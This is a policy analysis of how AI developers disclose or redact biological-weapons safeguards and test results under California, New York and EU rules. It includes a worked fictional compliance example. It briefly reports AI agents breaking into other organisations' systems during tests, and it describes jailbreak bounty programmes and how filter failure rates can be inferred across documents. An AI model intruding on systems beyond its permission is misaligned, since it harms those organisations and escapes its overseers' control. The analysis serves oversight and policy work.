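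Sources disagree about the date of the first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August and says the document was titled "Simple request for information". The 24 August date must be closer to correct, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

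The Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to selected developers of the most advanced models, whom it did not name. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarizes Euractiv's report, the Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor use after release, what access outside evaluators get, and whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations.

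The other set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives that figure for both sets combined, so readers could think that dozens of companies had to explain their safety measures.

Under Article 91 of the Act, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. These conditions give a company grounds to object to a vague or excessive request. They also allow the Commission to ask a precise question, such as how often a biological filter failed in the last round of testing, without requesting the whole test.

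The published accounts of the August requests mention no questions specifically about biology, though the questions about outside evaluators and monitoring bear directly on biological safeguards. The Commission has focused on hacking, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity and named the development of biological weapons among the more serious risks that could come later.

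Companies answered the first requests, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. She described information requests as the first step and said formal investigations were also possible.

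The same gap would be harder to notice in biology. When an AI agent attacks a company's servers, the company has good reason to make the attack public, as Hugging Face did in July. If a user gets dangerous instructions past a biological filter, there may be no outside victim to report it, so the AI Office would depend on the developer to detect and disclose the failure.

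## What have developers withheld about biology?

The AI Office and the two states depend largely on what developers write about their own biological safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a seventeen-page chapter on chemical and biological weapons with ten marked redactions. In September it published a system card that lists the same kinds of safeguard in one sentence with no marked redactions. The redacted chapter gives far more information about the safeguards.

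### What companies reserved the right to withhold

When SB 53 became law, five leading developers already had voluntary frameworks on catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, compared those frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice.

| Developer and framework | What it promised to publish | What it could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Key information on evaluation and release, including reports on capabilities and safeguards | No grounds recorded |
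| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Summaries of tests, reasons for release and, for models at its "High" threshold or above, safeguards | Redactions for security or proprietary reasons |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Yearly updates of the framework | Model details, test results and safeguard plans that it shares with governments in confidence |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (July 2025) | Model cards, research papers and openly released models | No grounds recorded |
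| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Benchmark results, internal AI use and its record of following the framework | Redactions for public safety, national security and intellectual property |

In the comparison, only OpenAI and xAI reserve a right to redact. xAI's third ground is broader than the trade secrets that SB 53 protects. For example, a company can own the copyright in a biology test that is no longer secret because many outsiders have seen it. OpenAI's "proprietary reasons" is equally broad. Either company would need narrower grounds to redact a document that SB 53 requires.

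Google DeepMind planned to tell governments when a model reached one of its critical capability levels. Information shared only in a private briefing would not appear as a redaction in a public document. Under SB 53, however, a briefing cannot replace the public summary of test results in the transparency report.

Meta relied on outsiders to examine the models it released openly. In July 2025, however, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would be "careful about what we choose to open source". The institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though Z.ai had a written policy of notifying only a regulator if a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk.

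These frameworks existed before the law required developers to publish them. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said on publication that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy.

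Anthropic publishes its most detailed account of its biological safeguards under its voluntary policy, and SB 53's redaction clause does not clearly cover voluntary reports. Anthropic could therefore argue that it does not have to explain to readers why text is missing from them.

### Ten redactions in one chapter

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all of the company's models. In a chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that its stronger models might already be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, though it was highly uncertain about this. It kept those models under its ASL-3 protections, the stricter of two sets.

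The chapter contains a good deal of evidence, including a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had a Claude model without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for concern was 2.8 times. Anthropic ran this trial, its most expensive test, with Claude Opus 4 and had not repeated it with the newer and more capable Opus 4.6, as the results table shows.

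Anthropic also specified who could use its models without the real-time filters. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, US government users with Secret or Top Secret clearance could use a separate product without the filters, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic paid outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably bypasses the safeguards across many questions. More than 100 hackers a month took part, each trying to get useful answers to eight harmful biological questions. Anthropic also reported that it had made reviewing past conversations a lower priority because the results were not actionable enough.

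It withheld text in ten places in this chapter.

| Where the redaction appears | What a reader can infer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Manual vetting of users exempt from the filters | It concerns the vetting | Public safety |
| Exemptions for a few hundred other users | It concerns those users or their access | Public safety |
| Payments to outside hackers | It concerns the programme | Public safety |
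| Searches of the dark web for jailbreaks and stolen credentials | It concerns the searches | Public safety |
| New criteria for granting exemptions | It concerns the criteria | Public safety |
| Claim that most known jailbreaks make the model less capable | It concerns the evidence or its limits | Public safety |
| Theft and wider release of a model | It concerns how that could happen or how Anthropic would respond | Public safety |
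| A whole subsection in the list of safeguards | Anthropic has something more to report about its safeguards | Public safety |
| One of five changes to the safeguards | Something changed | None |
| One of eight ways an attacker might get lasting help | Another way exists | None |

SB 53 requires a description of the "character and justification" of each redaction. Anthropic gave a reason for eight of the ten redactions, always in the same few words about public safety. None of the notices states what kind of information is missing, though for the first seven the reader can infer the subject from the sentence that carries the footnote. None cites a law. The report also lists an entire redacted appendix without naming its subject, so it is unclear whether it concerns biology.

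Most of the redactions are easy to defend. Details of how Anthropic vets exempt users could help someone pose as a legitimate laboratory, and the dark web sources it watches would be less useful if jailbreak sellers knew about them. SB 53's exception for descriptions that would cause harm could excuse not naming the way of getting help, since the name might show an attacker where to look. The exception would not explain why Anthropic left out the words "for public safety" there, when it used them everywhere else.

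Two of the redactions remove evidence that readers need to judge Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks are less dangerous than they seem because most of them make the model's answers worse, but it redacted material attached to that claim. Outsiders cannot tell what the missing text contains. If it lists jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact, that list would help attackers, but it would also be the best evidence against the claim. Anthropic also redacted one entry in its list of ways to get help. It assessed each of the others and called most of them unlikely. Readers cannot see its assessment of the redacted one, even though its overall rating of the risk as "very low but not negligible" has to take that one into account.

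Some useful facts are missing from the chapter without any notice. It gives no figure for how often the filters miss a dangerous request. For evidence gathered before the filters' release, Anthropic referred readers to a report from May 2025, but added that it had changed the filters significantly since that report. It also wrote that fixing the jailbreaks it found privately had taken longer than it had hoped, but did not give the number of jailbreaks or how many days the fixes took. It had earlier forecast that an effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in the previous six months, so the forecast looked cautious, but readers cannot make the same comparison for the private ones. Any of these figures might be in the redacted text, or Anthropic might have left them out.

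A "very low" risk rating in the report does not mean a very low risk under SB 53. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. That definition can cover an incident with just over fifty deaths or serious injuries.

### The filters that were off

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed a failure that did not appear in the unredacted text of the February report's biology chapter. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations in which contractors gave feedback on the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters had been off for these conversations for about nine months when the February report described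 filters that check inputs and outputs in real time.

Whether February's account was misleading depends on what Anthropic knew at the time. If Anthropic had not yet discovered the gap, it could not have disclosed it, and SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. If it did know, it either left the fact out or removed it in one of the marked redactions. The public cannot rule out any of these three possibilities.

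The company still deserves credit for the August disclosure. Nobody outside could have discovered the gap from the February report, and the company could have kept quiet about it, at least in public. The disclosure received less attention than it deserved. The Next Web considered the gap the most serious thing in the August report, but most press coverage led with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

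### A system card with nothing blacked out

On 1 September, two weeks after the August report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public, and vetted life scientists can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair contains many test results, and its findings on known biological weapons have no marked redactions.

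The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tests of planning work with viruses, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a virology exam with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Biology specialists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also reported that two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

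Anthropic published the results of an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the strongest team of generalists beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the firm that ran the exercise that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This is awkward for the company because its threshold for novel weapons concerns whether a model can replace rare specialists, and the result suggests that one might. A developer required to publish only a summary could have left the result out without disclosing the omission.

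Anthropic was less clear about whether the model had reached its lower threshold, which is significant help with known weapons. In the executive summary, it judged that the model has this capability. In the main text, it wrote that this was hard to say with full confidence and that it was treating the model as if it did, as a precaution. After the automated tests, it concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. Anthropic applies the stronger safeguards in each case, but a reader who needs a definite answer, such as an official checking whether the company followed its framework, will not find a consistent one.

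The biological safeguards get a single sentence, which lists real-time filters, controls on exemptions from them, payments to outside hackers, threat monitoring, rapid response to jailbreaks, and security against model theft. The February chapter described the same measures with numbers and dates. In September, Anthropic referred readers to the August risk report for why the remaining risk is "low, but still not negligible". The February wording was "very low". The change may reflect the filter gap or just looser phrasing, and Anthropic does not explain it in the system card.

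The system card can avoid redactions partly because the arguments that need them are in the August report, whose file name begins with "Redacted". If Anthropic uses the card as its transparency report, an attorney general could argue that the part of the August report the card relies on is also part of the transparency report, and that the redaction clause applies there too. Anthropic could reply that the law requires only a summary, which the card already provides.

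### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. The overview lists the seven things readers most need to know about the model's safety. The first is that Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and none of the seven mentions biology. The rest of the document may cover it, but officials, journalists and customers often read only the overview, so they would not learn how OpenAI rates Astra's biological capabilities.

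The card's jailbreak tests do cover biology. OpenAI instructed other AI models to write prompts that would defeat earlier versions of its chatbot, collected difficult ones on biological, violent and cybersecurity subjects, and reported the share that Astra refused. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, so Astra could not score well only by being familiar with one attacker's style.

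OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the filters and other safeguards that apply in practice. The company wrote that these safeguards make jailbreaks much more difficult, but the jailbreak chapter gives only the types of filter used. OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as possibly high risk. It did not explain in that passage how it flags them, which is reasonable for a monitoring rule.

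The overview and the chapter on jailbreaks contain no marked redactions. OpenAI does keep a public log of changes to the card, and on 9 September it recorded removing a chart from the section on alignment "to reduce confusion". The removal had nothing to do with biology, but the short entry meets both parts of the statutory formula, since it shows what the company removed and why. In its February footnotes, Anthropic gave only the reason.

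| | Anthropic's risk report, February 2026 | Anthropic's system card, September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra card, overview and jailbreak tests, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Possibly reached for known weapons; not reached for novel ones | Treated as reached for known weapons; not reached for novel ones | None mentioned in the overview |
| Tests and numbers | Trial of weapons planning, 2.5 times the control group (older model); virology exam with images, 0.48 | Virology planning, 0.81 and 0.87; exam with images, 0.58; expert rating, 2 out of 4 | Share of biological jailbreak prompts refused |
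| Safeguards | Five or more kinds, with numbers of exempt users and payments to hackers | The same kinds, in one sentence | Refusal training, stricter refusals for flagged users, and filters |
| Withheld, and why | Ten marked redactions, eight for public safety and two without a reason | No marked redactions in the findings on known weapons | No marked redactions |
| Law cited for withholding | None | None | None |

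### Comparisons by outsiders

The Future of Life Institute's comparison describes the frameworks without grading them, and it covers what companies promised, which may differ from what they later published. The institute notes that an internal advisory group at OpenAI judged that GPT-5-Thinking had reached the "High" threshold and required safeguards, but it does not name the kind of risk, which was biological.

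The STREAM comparison by Reed et al. came closer to grading biological reports. Several of the STREAM checklist's criteria are easy to apply to Anthropic's September card. Anthropic stated which tests it ran on a version of the model without safeguards, and that even this version sometimes refused, which could lower its scores. It gave margins of error for some tests and reported where experts disagreed. The 0.80 benchmark for the virology tasks also appears in the February report, so readers can see that Anthropic did not choose it after seeing the new result.

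The card is weaker on sample questions. It includes none with the three automated tests for known weapons, and refers readers to earlier system cards for detailed descriptions. Results are also hard to compare over time. February's 0.89 on the first virology task was the best of five attempts, from a different Claude model that had done better than Opus 4.6. The text does not label September's 0.81 as a best-of-five score, so the lower figure does not show that newer models are less capable.

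The virology exam with images is another example. Anthropic updated the exam's software and reported scores for two earlier models under both versions. Claude Opus 5 outscored Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 against 0.56) but scored lower on the new one (0.55 against 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but readers can judge for themselves only because the company published both sets of scores.

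Anthropic also announced that it will drop one of the three tests, which measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Its reason is that a good score may not mean the design would work in a laboratory. Dropping a test takes information away from the public, as a redaction does, but no redaction rule applies to it. Anthropic announced the change in advance, which gave biologists a chance to object.

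### Developers' reasons and their critics

Anthropic has explained its approach to redaction most fully in a separate report on the risk that its own models might sabotage its work. The two reasons it gave there for removing text were that the text might directly increase the risk of misuse, or that it might reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit does not justify. On paper, the second reason is stricter than SB 53's trade secret ground, which does not require weighing the public benefit.

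The sabotage report gives those two reasons together at the start, so readers cannot tell which applies to a given redaction. The February chapter on biology is clearer because none of its notices mentions commercial sensitivity.

Anthropic also wrote that it would ask internal and external reviewers of the sabotage report to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has read five passages missing from a public report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but that review concerned automated research, not biology.

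The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, paid less attention to missing text than to changes in the thresholds. In February, Anthropic's test for novel weapons was whether a model could give "uplift", meaning real help, to well-resourced groups. By September, the test was whether a model could replace the scarce experts who are now the main obstacle to making such weapons. Thezvi called the new wording strictly harder for a model to meet, and so a weakening of the policy. Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy document but as a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, and thezvi considered "clarification" a poor description.

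In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a later review of the August risk report, thezvi accepted that a shortage of experts is a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one, because a model might help with a novel weapon in other ways, such as by speeding up a team that already has its experts.

Experts gave Anthropic's model a median rating of 2, meaning that it saves specialists meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. That is arguably real help to a well-resourced group under the older wording of the threshold, but it clearly falls short under the newer one, because no expert rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist. In its defence, Anthropic says experts still found serious weaknesses, including few original ideas and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. The company also applied extra restrictions on dual-use biology despite concluding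 that the model was below the threshold, so the new definition did not weaken the model's protections.

According to the September card, the same definition applies in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic publishes for SB 53. If Anthropic materially changed that framework too, it had to publish a justification, but SB 53 does not require developers to point out that a new definition makes a threshold harder to reach.

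## How can one set of documents satisfy all three regimes?

A developer that sells the same model in California, New York and the EU can write one full file and cut shorter versions from it. This is easier and safer than writing separate documents, which the developer would have to keep consistent and whose public versions a reader could compare to fill gaps. The regimes have enough in common for this to work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington research institute, found that they share duties to assess and reduce risks and to publish safety protocols, "often in redacted form". They differ more in which risks they govern, but California, New York and the EU all cover biological weapons.

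### Eight items from one release

Suppose a fictional company, Corvane, puts a new model on sale in all three places on 1 March 2027. Corvane is a large frontier developer under both state laws and has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code, so it owes every duty under each regime. Its tests show that the model can significantly help with producing a known biological agent, which crosses the company's lower biological threshold. The model has not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns devising a new agent.

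Corvane's files contain eight items on the subject: its definition of the threshold, a list of the tests it ran, the scores, the model's answers to sample questions, the topics its filters cover (down to a list of agents and techniques), the share of dangerous requests the filters miss, its rules for vetted access, and a report by an outside laboratory that tested the model.

| Item | Must it appear in the state documents? | May Corvane redact it there? | Does it belong in the EU public summary? | Does the AI Office get it unredacted? |
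|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold definition | Yes, in the framework | No ground fits a general definition | Yes, in outline | Yes, in the framework |
| Test list | Only a summary of the assessment | Public safety, if a test's description names a sensitive method | In outline at most | Yes, with the tasks and scoring |
| Test scores | A summary of the results | Rarely; public safety for a breakdown by narrow skill | Yes, in outline | Yes, all relevant results |
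| Sample answers | No | Public safety, if Corvane includes any | No | Yes, at least five random ones per relevant test |
| Filter coverage | Broad subjects, as part of the safeguards | Public safety, for the detailed list | Yes, in outline | Yes |
| Filter failure rate | Not expressly | Public safety for a breakdown by subject; no clear ground for the overall rate | Not expressly | Yes, with the filters' limitations |
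| Vetted-access rules | General conditions of use | Cybersecurity or public safety, for identity checks | Yes, in outline | Yes |
| External evaluator's report | Only the extent of the evaluator's involvement | Perhaps other law, if Corvane includes it and owes confidentiality | No | Yes, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow |

Corvane may remove text from its Model Report where national security laws require it, but the Code has no such exception for the framework, which contains the threshold definition. The column on the EU summary is based on the assumption that publication is "necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and Corvane is the first to decide whether it is.

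Corvane should write its threshold definition to the European standard, which is the strictest because the Code requires measurable risk tiers, while the states only ask how a developer defines and assesses its thresholds. "Significant help" is not measurable by itself, so Corvane could add that a model crosses the threshold if people who use it score at least twice as high on a planning exercise as people who only have the internet. It can publish that sentence under all three regimes because a score cutoff gives an attacker no instructions.

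The state documents address filter coverage less directly. California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a transparency report to summarize "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework", without mentioning safeguards. In a footnote to its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for developers, METR connects this phrase to the framework's section on mitigations. On that reading, Corvane's system card must summarize the safeguards on this particular model, and describing the company's general approach in its framework is not enough. The reading is sensible, though no court has tested it.

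The failure rate is the least certain row. Both states require a developer to summarize the results of any assessment it makes under its framework. If Corvane's framework describes measuring the filters' failure rate as part of assessing catastrophic risk, the card must summarize the rate. But if the framework treats filters as something the company adds after the assessment, the card may only need to mention that Corvane added them. A company that wants to keep the rate private can therefore prepare for this when it writes its framework, before anyone measures the rate.

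Vetted access raises a similar question of wording, because the states require the card to include "generally applicable" restrictions on use, and a rule for a few hundred approved biologists may not count as one. In the Model Report, however, Corvane must describe every version of the model on the market and how their safeguards differ, so it has to tell the AI Office about the less restricted version. It can publish that this version exists and which kinds of institution qualify, without giving the steps it uses to check an applicant's identity.

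Corvane can avoid most of the trouble over the outside laboratory's report by settling the terms before testing begins. The Code lets evaluators control the publication of their findings, so the company should not assume it can reprint the report. The contract could allow Corvane to send the whole report to the AI Office and to publish who did the testing, how long they had and which version of the model they tested. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, notes that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. If Corvane gave the laboratory only five, readers could see that in the system card.

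### A notice in place of the filter list

In its system card, Corvane writes that its filters block dangerous requests about viruses, bacteria and toxins. In the full file, a list of the agents and techniques that the filters recognize comes next. In the public version, this sentence replaces the list:

> [We removed a half-page list of the biological agents and techniques that our filters recognize, because it would help people find dangerous subjects that the filters miss (public safety).]

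The sentence describes the character of the redaction by identifying the missing text as a list and giving its subject and approximate length. It also gives the justification, by naming one of the statutory grounds and explaining how publication would cause the harm. Anthropic's February 2026 notices usually gave only the ground.

An attacker learns very little from the notice. Any company with biological filters has a list like this, and the card already names the three broad subjects. The notice does not name an agent or reveal whether the filters handle one group worse than another. Corvane also gives the length as half a page, not as a number of entries. Someone testing the filters from outside could use an exact number to tell when they had found the whole list.

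Corvane cites only one ground because only one explains the redaction. It might also want to withhold the examples it used to train the filters, because they would save a rival time and money. If so, it should mark that as a separate redaction and call it a trade secret, so readers can tell the two reasons apart.

California and New York use the same wording for this duty, so one notice satisfies both. Both require the description in "any published version" of the document, which would include a translation or a web page with the same content. The Code does not require a notice in the public summary, but European readers will see the notice if Corvane publishes the same document there.

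### One file and the versions cut from it

The full internal file contains the framework, the unredacted system card, the test results and samples, the detailed descriptions of safeguards, the outside laboratory's report and the reason for each redaction. Corvane notes beside each passage which rule requires it and who may read it. It can then produce the other versions by removing text, rather than writing new accounts that might contradict the original.

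The regulator's version consists of the framework and the Model Report for the AI Office. The states receive much less, mainly summaries of risk from internal use. METR's sample framework has the developer send the same internal-use report to the AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. Corvane would also need to send the report to New York's DIGIT, which must agree to any schedule that isn't quarterly.

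The public version consists of the redacted framework and system card. These documents can also serve as the European summary, because the states require a developer to publish the framework itself, while the Code requires only a summarized version. The Code's public transparency measure doesn't prevent a company from publishing more. Corvane would have to add some material on other subjects, such as harmful manipulation, which the Code covers but SB 53 does not, as Kodama and Chen point out. For a model with no sensitive details, a single document could serve everyone, since a signatory may give the AI Office its Model Report through a public link.

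Using one framework everywhere can expose a company to extra penalties, because both states can penalize a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework. Suppose Corvane copies into its framework the Code's commitment to give independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Neither state requires that access, but either could penalize Corvane for breaking the commitment once it is in the framework. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise as little as possible in the shared document.

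Using separate documents reduces this problem. Anthropic says it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". This keeps the promises in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy outside the framework that state officials can enforce, although a misleading statement about those promises could still break the law.

Corvane must also decide whether to put its risk forecasts in the framework's main text or in a separate annex. The Code requires signatories to include in the framework an estimate of when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier they have reached so far. Neither state requires this. Corvane may want to keep its biological forecast private because rivals could use it to guess when the next model will arrive. If the forecast is in the main text, removing it from the public version is a redaction, which requires a ground and a notice.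 If it is in a separate annex written for the AI Office, Corvane can argue that the annex was never part of the document that the states require. This argument is plausible but untested, and New York officials could reply that their law defines a framework as the developer's documented protocols, wherever it keeps them.

A company that has not signed the Code could still use a combined file. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's guidelines, which suggest that such a company compare its measures with the Code's in a "gap analysis". The notes beside each passage in the full file would supply much of that analysis. The guidelines also warn that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, which gives them even more reason to keep their records well organized.

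### METR's sample framework

METR's sample combines rules from different places in one document. METR first published it in April 2025, based on a draft of the Code, and revised it in August to match the final text. The August version drew mainly on the Code and on practices common to existing company policies. In November, after California had passed SB 53, METR released version 1.2, which covers both the Code and SB 53. METR dedicated the document to the public domain, so any developer can copy it.

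Version 1.2 colours each passage by its source. One colour marks the contents that the Code specifically lists for a framework, and another marks text based on the Code's more general requirement to describe how a company assesses and reduces risk. A third marks text based on SB 53, and a fourth marks everything else, such as example methods and best practices. METR also added 92 footnotes, many of which cite the exact provision behind a sentence. A developer can therefore check which law, if any, requires a promise before deleting it.

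In some places METR only had to add a line. The Code requires a Model Report to describe how the company intends the model to behave, and METR's version also includes the release date, supported languages, types of output and restrictions on use, which SB 53 requires in a transparency report. In other places METR had to choose between different rules, most clearly on redaction, where it replaced the looser European rule with California's stricter one. In the August version, the developer promised to publish summaries, "potentially redacting" anything that would weaken safeguards or was commercially sensitive, as the Code allows. In the November version, the developer promises to publish the framework and model reports themselves and to redact only where necessary, on grounds close to California's.

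METR's sample lets a developer redact to protect "national security" and to comply with "applicable law", while California's clause covers the national security of the United States and compliance with federal or state law. A developer that copied the sample might think it could redact a passage because of a confidentiality duty under European law, which California's clause does not cover.

METR also included a promise, which neither state requires, to show all redacted text to an independent expert or auditor who can comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. It based the idea on Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. For Corvane's filter list, a biologist outside the company would read the half page and could object that most of it was harmless.

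In the section on model reports, the developer promises to share unredacted reports with "authorities like the EU AI Office", with an exception for national security laws. It is unclear whether "authorities" includes state officials. If Corvane copied the sentence into its published framework, California's Attorney General might argue that the company had promised to share text that SB 53 does not require it to share. Corvane could avoid this argument by naming the authorities it means.

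The sample does not settle how to comply in New York. METR says version 1.2 is meant to meet or exceed the Code and SB 53, and no colour marks text from the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had not yet signed. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that New York requires more detailed frameworks but is otherwise quite similar, and they did not treat its law separately. Their summary is fair overall, but the differences matter to anyone copying METR's text. The sample gives a developer ten days to report an incident that caused a death, unless there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York allows seventy-two hours for a critical safety incident. The sample also contains placeholders and short general statements that a developer would have to expand to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

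METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with either the Code or SB 53. It also does not consider the sample state of the art, which the Code requires signatories' frameworks to be. The sample is a good guide to where each requirement belongs, but Corvane would still have to supply the biological content and check every clause against the law.

### Which deadline comes first

| Event | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
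|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the framework | Publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Same | Send every confirmed update to the AI Office, unredacted, within five business days |
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | Same | At least every 12 months after a model's release |
| Release of a new model | Transparency report by the release date | Same | Model Report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts the company's good faith |
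| New information about a model on sale | New transparency report only for a substantially modified model | Same | Updated Model Report if the case for acceptable risk weakens materially, and normally every six months for the most capable models |
| Biological attack with the model's help that kills many people | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Initial report within 10 days |
| Keeping records | Redacted text for five years | Same | Detailed descriptions of tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release; incident records for at least five |

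Both states also require a report within twenty-four hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The outside laboratory needs access from 1 February to have the recommended twenty business days before Corvane's release on 1 March 2027. Corvane must confirm its updated framework by 15 February, two weeks before release, and the AI Office must then receive the full text by 22 February. The system card is due on 1 March. The complete Model Report is due the same day, or by 22 March if Corvane uses the extension.

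If the update is a material change, the state deadline for publishing it is 17 March, thirty days after Corvane adopted it. The company could apparently sell the model for sixteen days while the public could read only the old framework, and outsiders could not check the model's test results against the new biological threshold. In METR's sample, the developer avoids this gap by promising to publish its framework no later than the model's release. Corvane could go further and publish on 22 February, when it sends the full text to Brussels.

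The Code also requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and date. After checking this explanation for sensitive details, Corvane can also use it as the public justification that the states require. For example, "We added a test after outside researchers got past our filters" would satisfy both requirements without describing how the researchers did it.

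Incident reports are harder to combine because the authorities ask for different things. The Code's initial report must include the chain of events that led to the incident, but Corvane can leave the root-cause analysis to later reports. The state reports need only a short, plain description. The sensible course is to send every authority a first report within seventy-two hours and give the AI Office the rest as the investigation continues. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within sixty days of resolving the incident.

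The states' five-year retention period can end later than the Code's ten-year period. The Code's period starts when the model goes on sale, so Corvane must keep its descriptions of this model's filters until at least March 2037. If it publishes a corrected system card with a new redaction in 2034, it must keep the removed text until 2039, assuming that the states' five years run from publication. Corvane should therefore keep the full file until both periods have ended.

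### Where the regimes could conflict

Two rules conflict only if a company cannot obey both. Most of the apparent conflicts between the three regimes are differences in strictness, so Corvane can obey both rules by following the stricter one.

The states' "trade secrets" and the Code's "sensitive commercial information" do differ, but one document can satisfy both standards. The Code's glossary does not define its term either, but in ordinary usage "sensitive commercial information" is broader. It could include a disappointing safety score that would drive customers away from Corvane, whereas a score is hardly a trade secret just because customers would dislike it. Corvane might leave the score out of a separate European summary on commercial grounds, but it would still have to summarize the result in its system card for the states. In a single public version, it can use only the narrower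 trade-secret ground for anything the states require. The Code allows this, since a company may always decide that its own information is not too sensitive to publish.

Publishing a detail under one regime limits what Corvane can redact under the others. Once it describes a feature of its filters in a California document, it cannot call that feature a trade secret in New York. It would also struggle to argue that removing the detail from one website is "necessary" for public safety when another website displays it. Corvane can still file the filter list confidentially with the AI Office and redact it in public, because the Office must protect what it receives.

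Readers can also combine separate public versions to work out a detail that each one leaves out. Suppose Corvane reports in a European summary that its filters missed 30 of 1,000 dangerous test requests. In its system card it reports 12 misses in 600 requests about viruses and 8 in 300 about bacteria, and redacts the figures for toxins. By subtraction, the filters missed 10 of the 100 requests about toxins. That is 10%, compared with 2% for viruses and just under 3% for bacteria, so anyone with both documents can tell where the filters are weakest. Corvane therefore has to check each redaction against everything it has already published, including older versions and blog posts. Other people may also publish the redacted information. The Code normally lets independent evaluators publish their findings after at most thirty business days, so a redaction that was necessary in March may have no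 purpose in the next version.

No regime requires Corvane to tell the public something that its confidential file contradicts, but its public statements and the file can become inconsistent over time. Suppose the system card in March gives an overall failure rate of 3%, and in July a new way of evading the filters raises it to 12%. If this materially weakens Corvane's case that the risk is acceptable, the company must update its Model Report. It does not have to issue a new transparency report, because the model has not changed. The AI Office would then have the new rate while the public still had the old one.

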